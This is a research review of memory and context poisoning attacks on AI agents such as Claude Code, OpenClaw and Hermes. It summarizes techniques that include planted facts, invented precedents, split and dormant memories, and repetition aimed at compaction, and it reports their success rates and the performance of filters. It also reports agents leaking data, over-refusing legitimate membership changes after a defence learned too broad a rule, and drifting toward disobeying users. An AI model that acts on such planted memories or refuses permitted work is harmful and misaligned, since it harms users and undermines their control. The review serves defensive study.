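OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes these attacks in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as "Memory and Context Poisoning" (ASI06). OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* explains the entry with the Cisco case. The post's author co-leads the entry and also worked on the Cisco research, so the post is not an independent assessment of that case.

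A web page that misleads an agent once is a prompt injection. It becomes memory and context poisoning when the system keeps the attacker's text and continues to trust it, so that the text influences later plans and actions. The post includes hooks and local settings among the places where this can happen. Cisco's hook fits this category because it fed text to the model before every prompt. Mini Shai-Hulud's hooks fit less well because they launch malware and need not affect the model's reasoning.

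According to the post, developers should examine stored context as carefully as passwords and executable code. In particular, they should check it before reuse, keep it separate from trusted instructions and let users see it. In an interview with Help Net Security, Habler recommends more specific measures: recording where each memory came from, giving it an expiry date, requiring explicit permission to store it, and quarantining it if it turns out to be corrupted.

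Such measures would help most when the agent itself saves something false. They are weaker against a script like Cisco's, which writes to the files without going through the agent. The script wouldn't trigger a request for permission, and it could forge the source or extend the expiry date if the harness stored them in the same folder. To prevent such forgery, the harness would have to keep its records where the user's other programs can't change them.

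Anthropic's Claude Code lets a company put some settings in a system folder that ordinary users normally can't edit, and it enforces them regardless of the model's output. These settings can require a sandbox or block certain tools and file paths. They can limit the damage from a poisoned note, but they don't show whether the note is true.

Instruction files are vulnerable partly because of their format. Prompt Security notes that the AGENTS.md specification has no security model and does not distinguish documentation from privileged instructions. The developers of each harness therefore have to decide how far it should trust a file that an outsider may have written.

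Tenable and NVIDIA suggest measures developers can take without waiting for a new standard. Tenable recommends installing npm packages with their scripts disabled, which would have blocked the start of Cisco's attack. But some packages need those scripts to work, and the setting wouldn't have stopped NVIDIA's library, which wrote the file when the program used the library. Both companies also recommend protecting instruction and settings files against unexpected changes, and Tenable wants a second person to approve every edit to them in a repository.

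An automatic check for changes suits a project's instruction file, which people edit only occasionally. It is less useful for a memory file, because the agent may add a note in any session. An alert would show that the file had changed, but not whether the agent or a malicious script had written the new line.

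## False facts that agents save from what they read

An attacker doesn't need a script to alter an agent's memory if the agent saves the false claim on its own. An agent working on the invoice project might read in the README that the proxy makes certificate checks unnecessary, decide that later sessions will need this information, and save it.

Dash and colleagues studied this kind of attack. Their attacker can put text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, email, document or tool output, but can't edit memory files, change the system prompt or send messages as the user.

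### Four ways an agent writes to memory

Dash and colleagues describe four channels, which differ in what starts the write and what determines its content:

- **Explicit instruction.** The agent reads a request to remember something and saves it as worded. Such a request should come from the user, but a sentence on a web page can look the same.
- **A standing policy.** The system prompt asks the agent to save useful information whenever it finds some, and the model decides what qualifies. The policy can be vague. One version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, asked for anything relevant or important.
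- **Compaction.** The harness saves the summary of a full context window or a finished session to persistent memory.
- **Experience turned into a procedure.** After a task, the agent writes down the steps as a skill for similar tasks. A new workflow, a correction from the user or recovery from an error can prompt it to do so.

An attacker can exploit the standing policy with text that looks worth saving. To exploit compaction, the attacker repeats a claim in several wordings, because the summarising model may take repetition as a sign of importance. (Repetition can also backfire. In Dabirsiaghi's long sessions, the agent never acted on an approval that appeared four times.)

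An attacker poisons a procedure by getting a harmful step into a task that otherwise succeeds. Nous Research's Hermes, another open-source agent, revises its skills after using them and treats steps that ran without an error as validated. Later steps may then depend on the harmful one.

### Facts and precedents that contain no order

Like Schlichtkrull's false advertisement, a planted fact contains no instruction that a prompt-injection filter could detect. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, a network guide describes re-entering a password on a certain website as standard procedure. A genuine guide could contain the same sentence with the company's own web address, so a filter would have to check who owns the site to distinguish the two.

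An invented precedent is a record of a task that never took place. It lists the task, the steps and a successful outcome, in the format agents use to record their own experience. For the invoice project, it could describe a login error that disappeared after somebody turned off the certificate check. An agent that learns from past successes has a reason to repeat the steps, even though the record contains no instruction to do so.

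### What MPBench found

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases, to measure these attacks. The tasks involve email, documents, calendars, Slack messages, web browsing, scripts and skills. They ran the tests on OpenClaw and Hermes, both with default settings and GPT-OSS-120B as the model.

In the first session of each test, the agent works on a task that includes the planted text. A language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's claim. In a later session, the user makes a related request, and the checking model decides whether the response reflects the claim. The team calculated this later effect only for claims that the agent had saved, so the overall rate is

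share of attacks that change a later session = share saved × share of saved claims with a later effect

For planted facts, this gives about 27% for Hermes (64.5% × 42.1%) and about 0.5% for OpenClaw (8.3% × 5.9%). The table shows the percentages for all the attacks.

| Attack | Hermes: saved | Later effect | Overall | OpenClaw: saved | Later effect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit order to remember | 42.7 | 86.3 | 37 | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8 |
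| Order that applies once the user says "yes" | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70 | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9 |
| Repetition before compaction | 85.2 | 69.9 | 60 | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5 |
| Planted fact | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Invented precedent | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26 | 31.7 | 11.7 | 4 |
| Harmful step in a new skill | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Both agents saved invented precedents more often than explicit orders to remember something, but the orders had a much stronger effect once saved, possibly because an order specifies what to do, while the agent has to draw its own conclusion from a fact or precedent.

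Some of the attackers' goals in MPBench involve security judgements, such as skipping login checks or making the agent trust a bad source. Others are stealing data and promoting products. The results combine all these goals, and also combine script tasks with office work, so they don't give a separate attack success rate for coding. The paper also reports no later sessions with a clean memory for comparison. This matters little when the response contains the attacker's web address, which an agent with a clean memory would be unlikely to produce. It matters more when the agent merely recommends a risky shortcut, because it might have done that anyway.

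In the email, Slack and web cases, the team gave the agent the planted text directly and labelled it as untrusted. In real use, an agent might never open the page, but it might also read the text without that label.

### Why Hermes was easier to poison

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap between the agents to their rules for saving and loading memory. Hermes has a more permissive saving policy and a memory compaction threshold of only 2,200 characters. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw saves less and loads a memory only when the agent decides to search for it, so a false claim can stay in storage without ever reaching the model.

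For planted facts, the rules for saving and loading seem to matter about equally. Hermes saved nearly eight times as many planted facts as OpenClaw, and those it saved were about seven times as likely to affect a later session. Overall, a planted fact was about 55 times as likely to affect a later session in Hermes. But the agents may differ in other ways, and the team did not change one rule at a time to measure its effect.

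Claude Code loads memory more like Hermes does, since it reads the start of its index file in every conversation. This similarity isn't enough to make 27% a good estimate for Claude Code, which uses different models and has its own policy for saving notes.

The success of these attacks can vary greatly between models. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about the user through documents, web pages and code repositories. The attack succeeded in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it succeeded in only 15 of the 200 cases designed to influence an agent's actions. An automatic search had optimised the wording to get the claims saved, so these rates are little guide to how often agents save plainly worded false facts. They do show why MPBench's results from one model may not apply to others.

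Loading memories only through a search doesn't fully protect an agent either. Pulipaka and colleagues reworded some planted memories to resemble likely user requests, which increases the chance that a search will find them.

### False success stories in documentation

MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, an agent that analyses data by writing and running code, can save records of successful tasks and use them later as examples for similar tasks. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) used documentation to plant false records of success in this memory.

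A file that looked like ordinary project notes included code that the agent could run. The code created a memory of 110 records, of which 100 were harmless and 10 presented dangerous shortcuts as proven methods. Some of these shortcuts skipped data checks and marked them as passed, while others ran a script from a remote server or uploaded data to an outside address.

The agent searches this memory both by shared words and by similarity of meaning. It takes up to three records from each search, so a false record needs to match the user's request in only one of these ways. Across 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (48%) were false, although false records made up only 9% of the memory.

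The test favoured the attacker because Srivastava and He wrote both the requests and the false records, and their code supplied all the competing harmless records. A memory built up over months of real work might contain harmless records that match the requests better. Srivastava and He write in their abstract that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they report only which records it retrieved. The test used GPT-4o, now an old model.

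The attack also depends on the agent running the attacker's code, which then writes the records. OpenAI's objection to NVIDIA's attack applies here too, because an attacker who can run code may be able to do more direct damage. The objection doesn't apply to Dash and colleagues' invented precedents, because the agent only has to read them and decide they are worth saving.

### An order to remember, tested on Claude Code

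*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, September 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenClaw with two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-Max. The user gave the agent a quiz question as text, an image or a PDF. The question came with a planted instruction, usually written as if by the user, to remember a rule, such as inviting an extra person to every new calendar event. The user then requested a routine office task in a new session.

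Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of attempts and followed it in 81.7% of the later tests. OpenClaw saved it in 73.7% of attempts and followed it in 55.5% of the later tests. Some of the rates for following the rule are higher than the rates for saving it, which suggests that every later test began with the rule already in memory. If so, the agent would both save the rule and later follow it in about 55% of attempts on Claude Code and 41% on OpenClaw.

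The attack uses an explicit order and succeeds if private information leaks during office work, so these figures don't measure security judgements about code. The results also don't describe the usual version of Claude Code, because none of the tests used Claude models.

Claude Code saved the rule in 91% of attempts when it was in plain text, 62% when it was in a PDF and 48% when it was in an image. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because text enters the prompt directly, while the agent has to open the other formats with a tool. When the planted sentence is part of the user's own message, the agent has little evidence that somebody else wrote it, so the rates for PDFs and images are a better guide to how often it would save a rule from a file it opens itself.

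The team also put a warning before and after the user's request, telling the agent not to save outside rules without confirmation. In the calendar test, this cut Claude Code's saving rate from 83% to 7% for PDFs and from 66% to 2% for images, but only from 97% to 84% for text. Once a rule was in memory, Claude Code followed it in 96.7% of runs, with or without a warning in the later session.

Harmless work between the sessions may weaken the attack. The team tested four office tasks on each agent and found no consistent decline in the attack's success rate as the number of harmless tasks increased. But after five harmless tasks, the rate was lower than at the start in all eight combinations of agent and office task. Most of the declines were small, though one was from 87% to 50%.

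*Bad Memory* by Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex rarely change their own instruction files because of outside text. The evidence for this claim is thin. According to a footnote, the team tried such attacks during an initial exploration, but the main tests began with the malicious text already in the files. The team ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. These models may explain much of the difference from Huang and colleagues' results.

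### Filters at the moment of writing

Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing prompt-injection filters could catch MPBench's attacks before the agent saved anything. In the table, "explicit" attacks contain recognisable commands or repetition, while "subtle" attacks include planted facts and invented precedents.

| Filter | Explicit attacks caught (%) | Subtle attacks caught (%) | Harmless texts flagged (%) |
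|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |

PromptArmor did best of the filters, probably in part because its language model, with 70 billion parameters, is far larger than the others, but it still missed more than half of the subtle attacks. Retraining PIGuard on poisoned memories raised its detection of subtle attacks from 18% to 47%, with false alarms on about 5% of harmless texts. The paper calls the gains from retraining modest, which is fair for all attacks combined but understates the improvement on subtle ones.

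These filters inspect the text an agent reads. A write-time defence instead inspects each proposed memory before the agent stores it. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested several such defences with ten models and 1,227 cases, which fall into three groups:

- **Direct attacks** put the whole false claim in one memory, such as a wrong address for a company's server.
- **Split attacks** spread the claim over several memories that each look harmless.
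- **Dormant attacks** store a rule that takes effect only in a certain situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report.

The table shows how often the agent gave the answer that the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Direct (%) | Split (%) | Dormant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Check for consistency with existing memory | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language model judges each new memory | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
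| Filter for unusually novel memories | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| Lower ranking for unreliable sources when loading | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Combination of defences | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check stopped most direct attacks, but more than a fifth of the other attacks still worked. A split attack is hard to catch by checking memories one at a time. In the invoice project, one note might record that outside traffic goes through a proxy, another that the proxy inspects certificates, and a third that checking certificates twice causes login errors. Each note could be true and useful, but together they suggest turning off the project's certificate check.

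Splitting an attack across several notes also creates a weakness, because the attack may work only if the agent loads all of them at the same time. In 39% of the split cases under write-time defences, the notes entered memory but the agent did not retrieve all of them. Ranking sources by reliability helped most against split attacks, perhaps because losing a single note can break the chain of reasoning.

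In Gao and colleagues' tests, the language-model judge reduced dormant attacks by 75% and direct ones by 73%. These results cast doubt on their argument that write-time checks have a structural blind spot for dormant attacks because the harm appears only later. A dormant rule usually states both the condition and the harmful action, so a careful judge can recognise the danger before the condition occurs.

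A filter can also check whether a memory would lead to insecure code, rather than whether it looks like an attack. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, and it caught all 57 risky memories. But the test included no harmless memories, so it doesn't show how many useful notes the filter would block. The risky memories also named insecure techniques openly. Such a filter could flag advice to turn off certificate checks without checking whether the proxy exists. It would have more trouble with a false claim that a package server belongs to the company, because adding an internal server is often legitimate.

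Checking notes carefully matters more when many agents share a memory. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that reviews notes and scores their trustworthiness before they become guidance for a whole company. The system also keeps accepted notes open to revision.

Srivastava and He propose that the agent add a cryptographic signature to each record after a successful task and later ignore unsigned records. This would block records written by an attacker's code if the code can't use the signing key. However, if a successful task included a harmful step, the agent would still sign the record.

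### From a saved claim to insecure code

Most of these attacks target general assistants. Of MemPoison's 1,227 cases, 240 involve coding or terminal work, but the main results combine them with office, web and desktop tasks. An attack counts as successful if the agent gives the attacker's chosen answer, which need not concern security. Researchers have to test the code itself to find out how memory affects its security.

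For each coding task, Chen and colleagues stored a preference for an insecure technique in the memory of four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok), with easier debugging as the reason. The share of vulnerable code rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language. Adding up to 14 harmless preferences to ChatGPT's memory did not weaken the effect.

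The researchers entered these preferences themselves, as a user would, so the assistants were following what appeared to be the user's wishes. The results therefore show how a claim can affect an assistant that has attributed it to the user, but not how often an assistant would attribute claims in outside text to the user.

Memory also made the influence harder to notice. When the preference was in the user's current message, ChatGPT mentioned it in 56% of its answers and Gemini in 57%. When it came from memory, the rates fell to 2% and 10%. These tests used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which date from 2025 or earlier.

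*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested real coding agents with a malicious CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file and found no clear effect on the security of their code. The researchers placed the file in C and C++ repositories and wrote in it that internal code should trust its inputs and leave out defensive checks. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with models from Qwen and DeepSeek. The share of secure code rose in four of the six comparisons, and the changes ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points.

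This doesn't show that such files are harmless. Each agent attempted each of the 36 tasks only once per version of the file. The researchers say that a change of fewer than six tasks could be due to chance, so the study could have missed an effect of more than ten percentage points. The files also gave general advice, whereas the memories in Chen and colleagues' study named the exact insecure technique for each task.

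The next table compares what the tests measured.

| Test | Type of work | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | General assistance, some scripts | Saving and later effect, with security judgements and data theft combined |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | General assistance | Saving, retrieval and later behaviour |
| Srivastava and He | Data analysis with code | Retrieval of false records |
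| Huang and colleagues | Office tasks in Claude Code and OpenClaw | Saving and data leaks |
| Gao and colleagues | Mixed, with 240 coding or terminal cases | Answers that match the attacker's target |
| Chen and colleagues | Coding in chat assistants | Vulnerable code after a stored user preference |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Coding in repositories | Vulnerable code with a planted instruction file |

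None of these tests covers the full sequence in which an agent reads a false claim in a repository, saves it to its own notes, and writes insecure code because of it in a later session.

A developer may get some warning if the agent mentions a suspicious note or file. Claude Code named the planted file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one case, it said it had left out checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that a malformed input could still cause an error. OpenCode rarely mentioned the file. In 18 of its sessions, the model described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in only four of the final messages.

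## Security habits that drift over many sessions

Most attacks on an agent's memory depend on a particular false note, which somebody could in principle find and delete. An agent's judgement might also change gradually. Suppose a developer on the invoice project keeps telling the agent to go ahead with small fixes without asking. The agent saves this preference, then records that several unapproved changes went well, and a few weeks later installs a new package without asking. Each note would look reasonable by itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this kind of drift as having no discrete payload or trigger.

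At least three processes could cause this drift. Repeated exposure to similar text could make a risky action seem normal to the agent. The agent could treat its own earlier conclusions as evidence, so that a guess in one session becomes a precedent in the next. It could also draw too broad a rule from a single event, and its behavior would then change suddenly, even if people noticed the change slowly.

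### Routine conversations and weaker confirmation rules

In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary conversations loosen an agent's stored rules about asking for confirmation, using tools and acting on its own. They used OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its memory, instructions and user profile in text files it can edit.

The team combined seven patterns of interaction, five types of assistance (such as scheduling and workflow) and two languages (English and Chinese) to make 70 routine conversations. Each has 24 user messages and the agent's replies. They also made four matched versions of each conversation with one inserted instruction, presented as a tool's output, a summary of old logs, a skill recommendation or a note from outside. The 70 routine and 280 injected conversations make up the 350 settings.

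The team's measure, the Harm Score, examines the lines that the agent added to its files. A program searches them for combinations of phrases, such as a word for "approval" near "no need", and rates each file from 0 to 3 for weaker authorisation, wider tool use and unchecked autonomy. Then

file score = weight × (authorisation + tool use + autonomy) ÷ 3

A file's weight is 3 for long-term memory and core instructions, 2 for identity and user profiles, and 1 for short-term notes. The Harm Score is the sum of the scores of all changed files. In one routine conversation, the agent added 69 lines to its long-term memory, including "Execute first". The file got the highest rating, 3, in all three areas, so it scored 3 × (3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3 = 9.

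The table shows the average scores, along with the results of StateGuard, the team's defence.

| Model | Routine | With one injection (average of four versions) | All settings with StateGuard | StateGuard's false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.40 | 0.06 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.54 | 0.05 | 59 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 6.36 | 0.14 | 49 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.46 | 0.03 | 61 |

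The injections made almost no difference on average. Xu and colleagues conclude that routine conversations can be nearly as harmful as an attack, but their "routine" users asked for much the same thing as the injections. In the one conversation the paper prints in full, the user tells the agent in the second message to do small actions without asking every time, and later to make this the default and carry it into similar tasks. The score also counts only the strongest match in each area of a file, so an injection that repeats the user's request often can't raise it.

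This weakens the claim that the change is unintended. The agent mostly wrote down what the user had said, although a user who is tired of questions about meeting notes may still want to be asked about payments. A better control would be a set of conversations in which nobody asks for fewer checks. The team came closer to this with 50 conversations based on real chat logs. Scores were lower, but every model still made some risky edits. However, the team had to expand each log to 24 messages, which may have added requests for fewer checks.

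The experiment also doesn't show drift over many sessions, because the team reset the agent's files after every conversation. They didn't test whether the new notes led to unsafe actions later.

StateGuard compares the agent's files before and after each interaction and reverses edits that look dangerous. Its strongest version, in which three language models vote on each edit, missed only 4–5% of risky edits and cost less than half a cent per conversation. But it also reversed about half or more of the harmless edits, partly because its instructions treat ambiguous edits as dangerous. Losing that many useful notes would make the agent a poor personal assistant. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits instead, which would keep the useful notes. This would do little for the user in the printed conversation, because that user had asked for exactly those changes.

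### One planted instruction over sixty sessions

Researchers have to follow the same memory through later sessions to find out whether an influence grows or fades. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) did this with 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. In the main tests, they planted one instruction in a tool result during the first session. Each later session started with a fresh context window, so the instruction could affect it only through memory.

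The team tested 93 sequences with one type of task and 31 that mixed all four types, with up to 60 sessions each. Another 31 repeated the mixed sequences after the agent's memory had taken in about 48 harmless conversations. The team ran the sequences with GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems, and counted how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in later sessions, such as sending a small payment.

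| Memory system | One task type, original wording (%) | One task type, optimised wording (%) | Mixed tasks (%) | Mixed tasks after a long harmless history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0 | 44.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 7.8 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 15.3 | 46.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 20.4 | 29.8 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

In the mixed sequences, the effect faded with distance in every system except Letta, where it stayed at about 15% from the first ten sessions afterwards to those more than 30 sessions later. Letta supplies part of its memory in every session, while the other systems have to find the instruction by searching. The evidence for the longest distances is limited because only six of the 31 mixed sequences were long enough.

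Letta also went from the most affected system to the least affected when its memory already held a long harmless history. The planted instruction apparently no longer reached the part of memory that Letta always loads. A test on an empty memory can therefore incorrectly rank an agent that has been in use for months.

One sign of accumulation was that agents sometimes saved a record of following the planted instruction, and later sessions retrieved that record too. With the optimised wording, such copies appeared in 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned memory, compared with 18–40% with the original wording. The copies might strengthen the attack by making the instruction look like established practice, or they could just be a by-product of a stronger attack, since an agent that obeys more often leaves more records. Either way, they didn't outweigh the decline in most systems.

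### A defence that learns to block legitimate work

A security judgement can also become too strict. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied SED, a defence that learns from attacks. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes a general rule against that behaviour and stores it for later tasks.

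Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in Slack content telling the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent followed it, and SED correctly identified the harm. But SED often wrote a rule that was too broad and treated membership changes as unsafe even when the user had asked for them.

In the clean control, where SED had learned from a different attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After SED learned from one membership attack, the agent completed only 18 of 50 and refused at least one in each of the ten runs. It still completed all unrelated tasks and blocked all 60 later injections, so a test that measured only blocked attacks would have missed these refusals.

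An attacker can corrupt an agent's security judgement by causing it to treat safe actions as unsafe. On the invoice project, an agent that had once installed a malicious package from an unknown server might learn to accept only the public registry and refuse even the company's own server. This error is less dangerous than installing malware, but it stops legitimate work, and a frustrated developer may turn the defence off.

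The change was sudden, since more attacks of the same kind didn't broaden the rule. The success rate recovered to about 60–65% over later harmless tasks, but the rule stayed in memory and requests to add several people at once were still affected. The attack requires an agent that obeys the first injection. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 refused it in all their tests, so SED had no harmful event to learn from.

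However, SED can make the same mistake without an attacker. Its judge sometimes classed legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague, as harmful and could then write a rule against them. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

In a separate batch of runs, two remedies helped the poisoned agent complete more legitimate requests. Without either remedy, it completed 52%. The rate rose to 82% when SED also received a similar but harmless example before writing its rule, and to 88% with an automatic check that tried each new rule on invented legitimate requests and narrowed it if necessary. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the rate rose from 44% to 72% with the harmless example and to 60% with the check. Some refusals continued even when the rule contained the right exception, so correcting the text of a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will apply it correctly.

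### Answers that return as memories

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested whether an agent gets worse when its own answers become part of its memory. They gave nine models a mixture of correct and misleading notes, then made three related requests, adding the model's answer to its memory after each one. In half of the tests, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers.

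The 108 question cases covered everyday topics such as health, finance and privacy, and the 83 tool cases involved tasks such as email. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses, calculated from the results for each model.

| Test | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| Questions, biased feedback | 76 | 84 | 86 |
| Tool tasks, no feedback | 76 | 82 | 84 |
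| Tool tasks, biased feedback | 75 | 86 | 90 |

The rise in the tool tasks without feedback looks like drift, but two Qwen models showed a similar rise when they had no memory at all, from 78% to 89%. The later requests were probably just harder. The useful comparison is within a round. By round 3, biased feedback had raised the rate of unsafe responses by about ten percentage points for questions and six for tool tasks. (The paper's text gives a lower overall average for round 2 without feedback, 75.2%, but its results for the individual models average 79.6%.)

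The misleading notes at the start had a much larger effect than later drift. In round 1 of the question cases, before any drift could begin, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 27% of the time without memory and 67% with it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the questions were about software security.

The feedback result is plausible for coding because a developer sees immediately that a task took less time, but may not discover for months that the agent skipped a check. If the agent records which approaches earned praise, it will tend to record the shortcut as a success.

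### Telling the three explanations apart

A rise in an agent's mistakes doesn't show that memory caused them. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Remembering More, Risking More* with 1,867 emails from an Enron employee. Safety violations accumulated as an agent with memory worked through the mailbox, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory. The emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

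To remove this effect, the team saved copies of the memory at different points and tested each on the same requests. The tests didn't add anything to memory, and an agent without memory answered the same requests as a control. For office assistants, mistakes caused by memory generally increased as memory grew. Systems that favoured recent entries changed little, while those that searched widely through old material got worse. Shuffling the past interactions mostly preserved the increase, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. The absolute rates are too high, because human reviewers confirmed only half of the memory-related violations that the automatic judge reported.

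In a second experiment, closer to coding, Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave two agents, OpenClaw and SecLaw, 20 developer tasks such as running a health check on a service. In each test, the agent's memory contained a workflow note it had written itself, which could lead it to expose a password. The team added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless developer conversations around the note. In all seven combinations of agent and model they tested, the agents exposed passwords more often as this surrounding text grew, and no agent warned about the problem.

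The note stayed the same, so a new false claim can't explain the increase. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest two causes: a longer memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and frequent talk of settings and services makes access to passwords seem routine. Only the second is a change of habit. A test with the same amount of text about cooking would help separate the two causes, since it would lengthen the memory without making access to passwords seem routine. The effect may be small for some models. GPT-5.4 reached only 10% on OpenClaw, or two tasks out of 20.

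The effect of an agent reusing its own conclusions is harder to isolate. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent running Qwen2.5-72B built up a memory while solving standard programming problems, and its refusal rate in a safety test then fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether the agent learned from its own reasoning or just had more examples of completed tasks in its context.

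The following table sets out a suitable test for each explanation.

| Explanation | What to change | What to keep fixed | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | The amount and topic of harmless text in memory | The test tasks and any risky note | Al-Tawaha and colleagues, but with only one type of text |
| Reuse of the agent's own conclusions | Whether its answers enter memory | The starting memory and the requests | Xie and colleagues, but without a version in which the starting memory stays frozen |
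| Overgeneralised lesson | How closely later tasks resemble the original event | The number of events | Noor and Jiang |

Researchers could also delete notes and repeat the test. If deleting one note restores the agent's judgement, the change had a single decisive cause. If the judgement recovers only after they delete many notes, that is better evidence of gradual change. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes a related measurement for agents in use, estimating how much each retrieved memory contributed to a possible drift.

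Gradual exposure need not produce a gradual change either, as the sudden shifts in Churina and colleagues' training experiment showed.

### How closely the tests resemble months of coding

Most of the simulated histories are short: 24 messages in one conversation, three rounds of questions, 20,000 tokens of memory or at most 60 task sessions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues came closest to testing long use. They tested office assistants with two simulated histories of about 4,000 interactions each, as well as the Enron emails, but these assistants handled correspondence rather than code. A real coding project would include code reviews, failed tests, new model versions and developers who correct the agent.

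These differences could make drift weaker or stronger. Corrections should help, but Chen and colleagues found that chat assistants saved a new preference as an extra entry instead of overwriting the stored insecure one, so a later search could still find the old one. Coding agents that edit plain text files may be better at replacing old preferences.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested real coding work, though on small projects. An agent in OpenCode completed 12 tasks in random order under an AGENTS.md instruction to favour one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite. GPT-5 mini increasingly ignored an instruction to skip a login check for speed, and from the ninth task it restored the check every time. When the instruction was to favour security and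 the comments contained arguments for speed, the agents rarely departed from the instruction.

Coding agents may therefore often drift towards caution, at least when text in the project appeals to security. This can be harmful, because somebody could invent a security concern to make an agent disobey its user. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception to the pattern, as it followed comments that urged it to export user records without anonymising them. The study covered only three models and ten runs of each test, and it measured change over a series of tasks, not through notes saved between sessions.

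*PRECEPT* (2026) uses a design that could measure that step. An agent first writes insecure code and fixes it after seeing failed security tests. It then gets a related task in the same session, in a new session with only the notes it chose to save, or in a new session after being asked to write down what it learned. A baseline condition shows how well the agent does on the related task without the earlier failure. Researchers could use the same four conditions to test a bad lesson instead of a good one.

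None of these memory tests lets insecure code build up in the project itself. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents write less secure code when related code in the project is insecure, and that the effect grows with the amount of such code. If an agent on the invoice project turns off one certificate check, the next agent may copy the pattern without reading any notes, and its code then becomes another example for later agents to copy. The experiments covered only one step of this cycle, so nobody has yet measured how much insecure code would build up over months.

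## Auditing and repairing an agent's memory

Suppose an auditor reviewing the invoice project months later finds this entry in the agent's notes: "This project connects without certificate checks because the proxy handles them." The entry is in a text file, so the auditor can find it without probing the model's weights. The auditor still has to establish who wrote it, whether it is true, which decisions it affected and whether copies remain. The agent's account is weak evidence because, as the setup tests showed, a pointed question can change what an agent notices.

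### What the files and logs contain

Claude Code's notes don't identify the page or file behind a claim, so the auditor has to check the session transcript to see what the agent read just before it wrote the note. If Claude Code has deleted that transcript, no record of the note's origin remains. The agent may also have written the note from a session summary that left out the source. A program can check such a summary against the user's messages, but only while the harness still has them.

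If the transcript shows no write to memory at the relevant time, a script may have edited the file directly, as in Cisco's demonstration.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes several other memory systems, which keep different records. The built-in memories of OpenClaw and Hermes are mainly text, while Mem0, a separate memory service, adds timestamps and a history of changes. A-MEM, a research system, also counts how often the agent has retrieved each note. None of the fields listed in the paper identifies the web page or file that a note came from.

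The table shows what an auditor can usually learn from such records.

| Question | What files and logs usually contain | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the claim? | The time of writing and perhaps a transcript | The original source, and proof that the agent wrote the note |
| Is it true? | Text that the agent had read | Evidence about the network itself |
| What did it affect? | Signs that the agent loaded the note | What the agent would have done without it |
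| Do copies remain? | Files that the auditor can search | Links from the note to code and other notes based on it |

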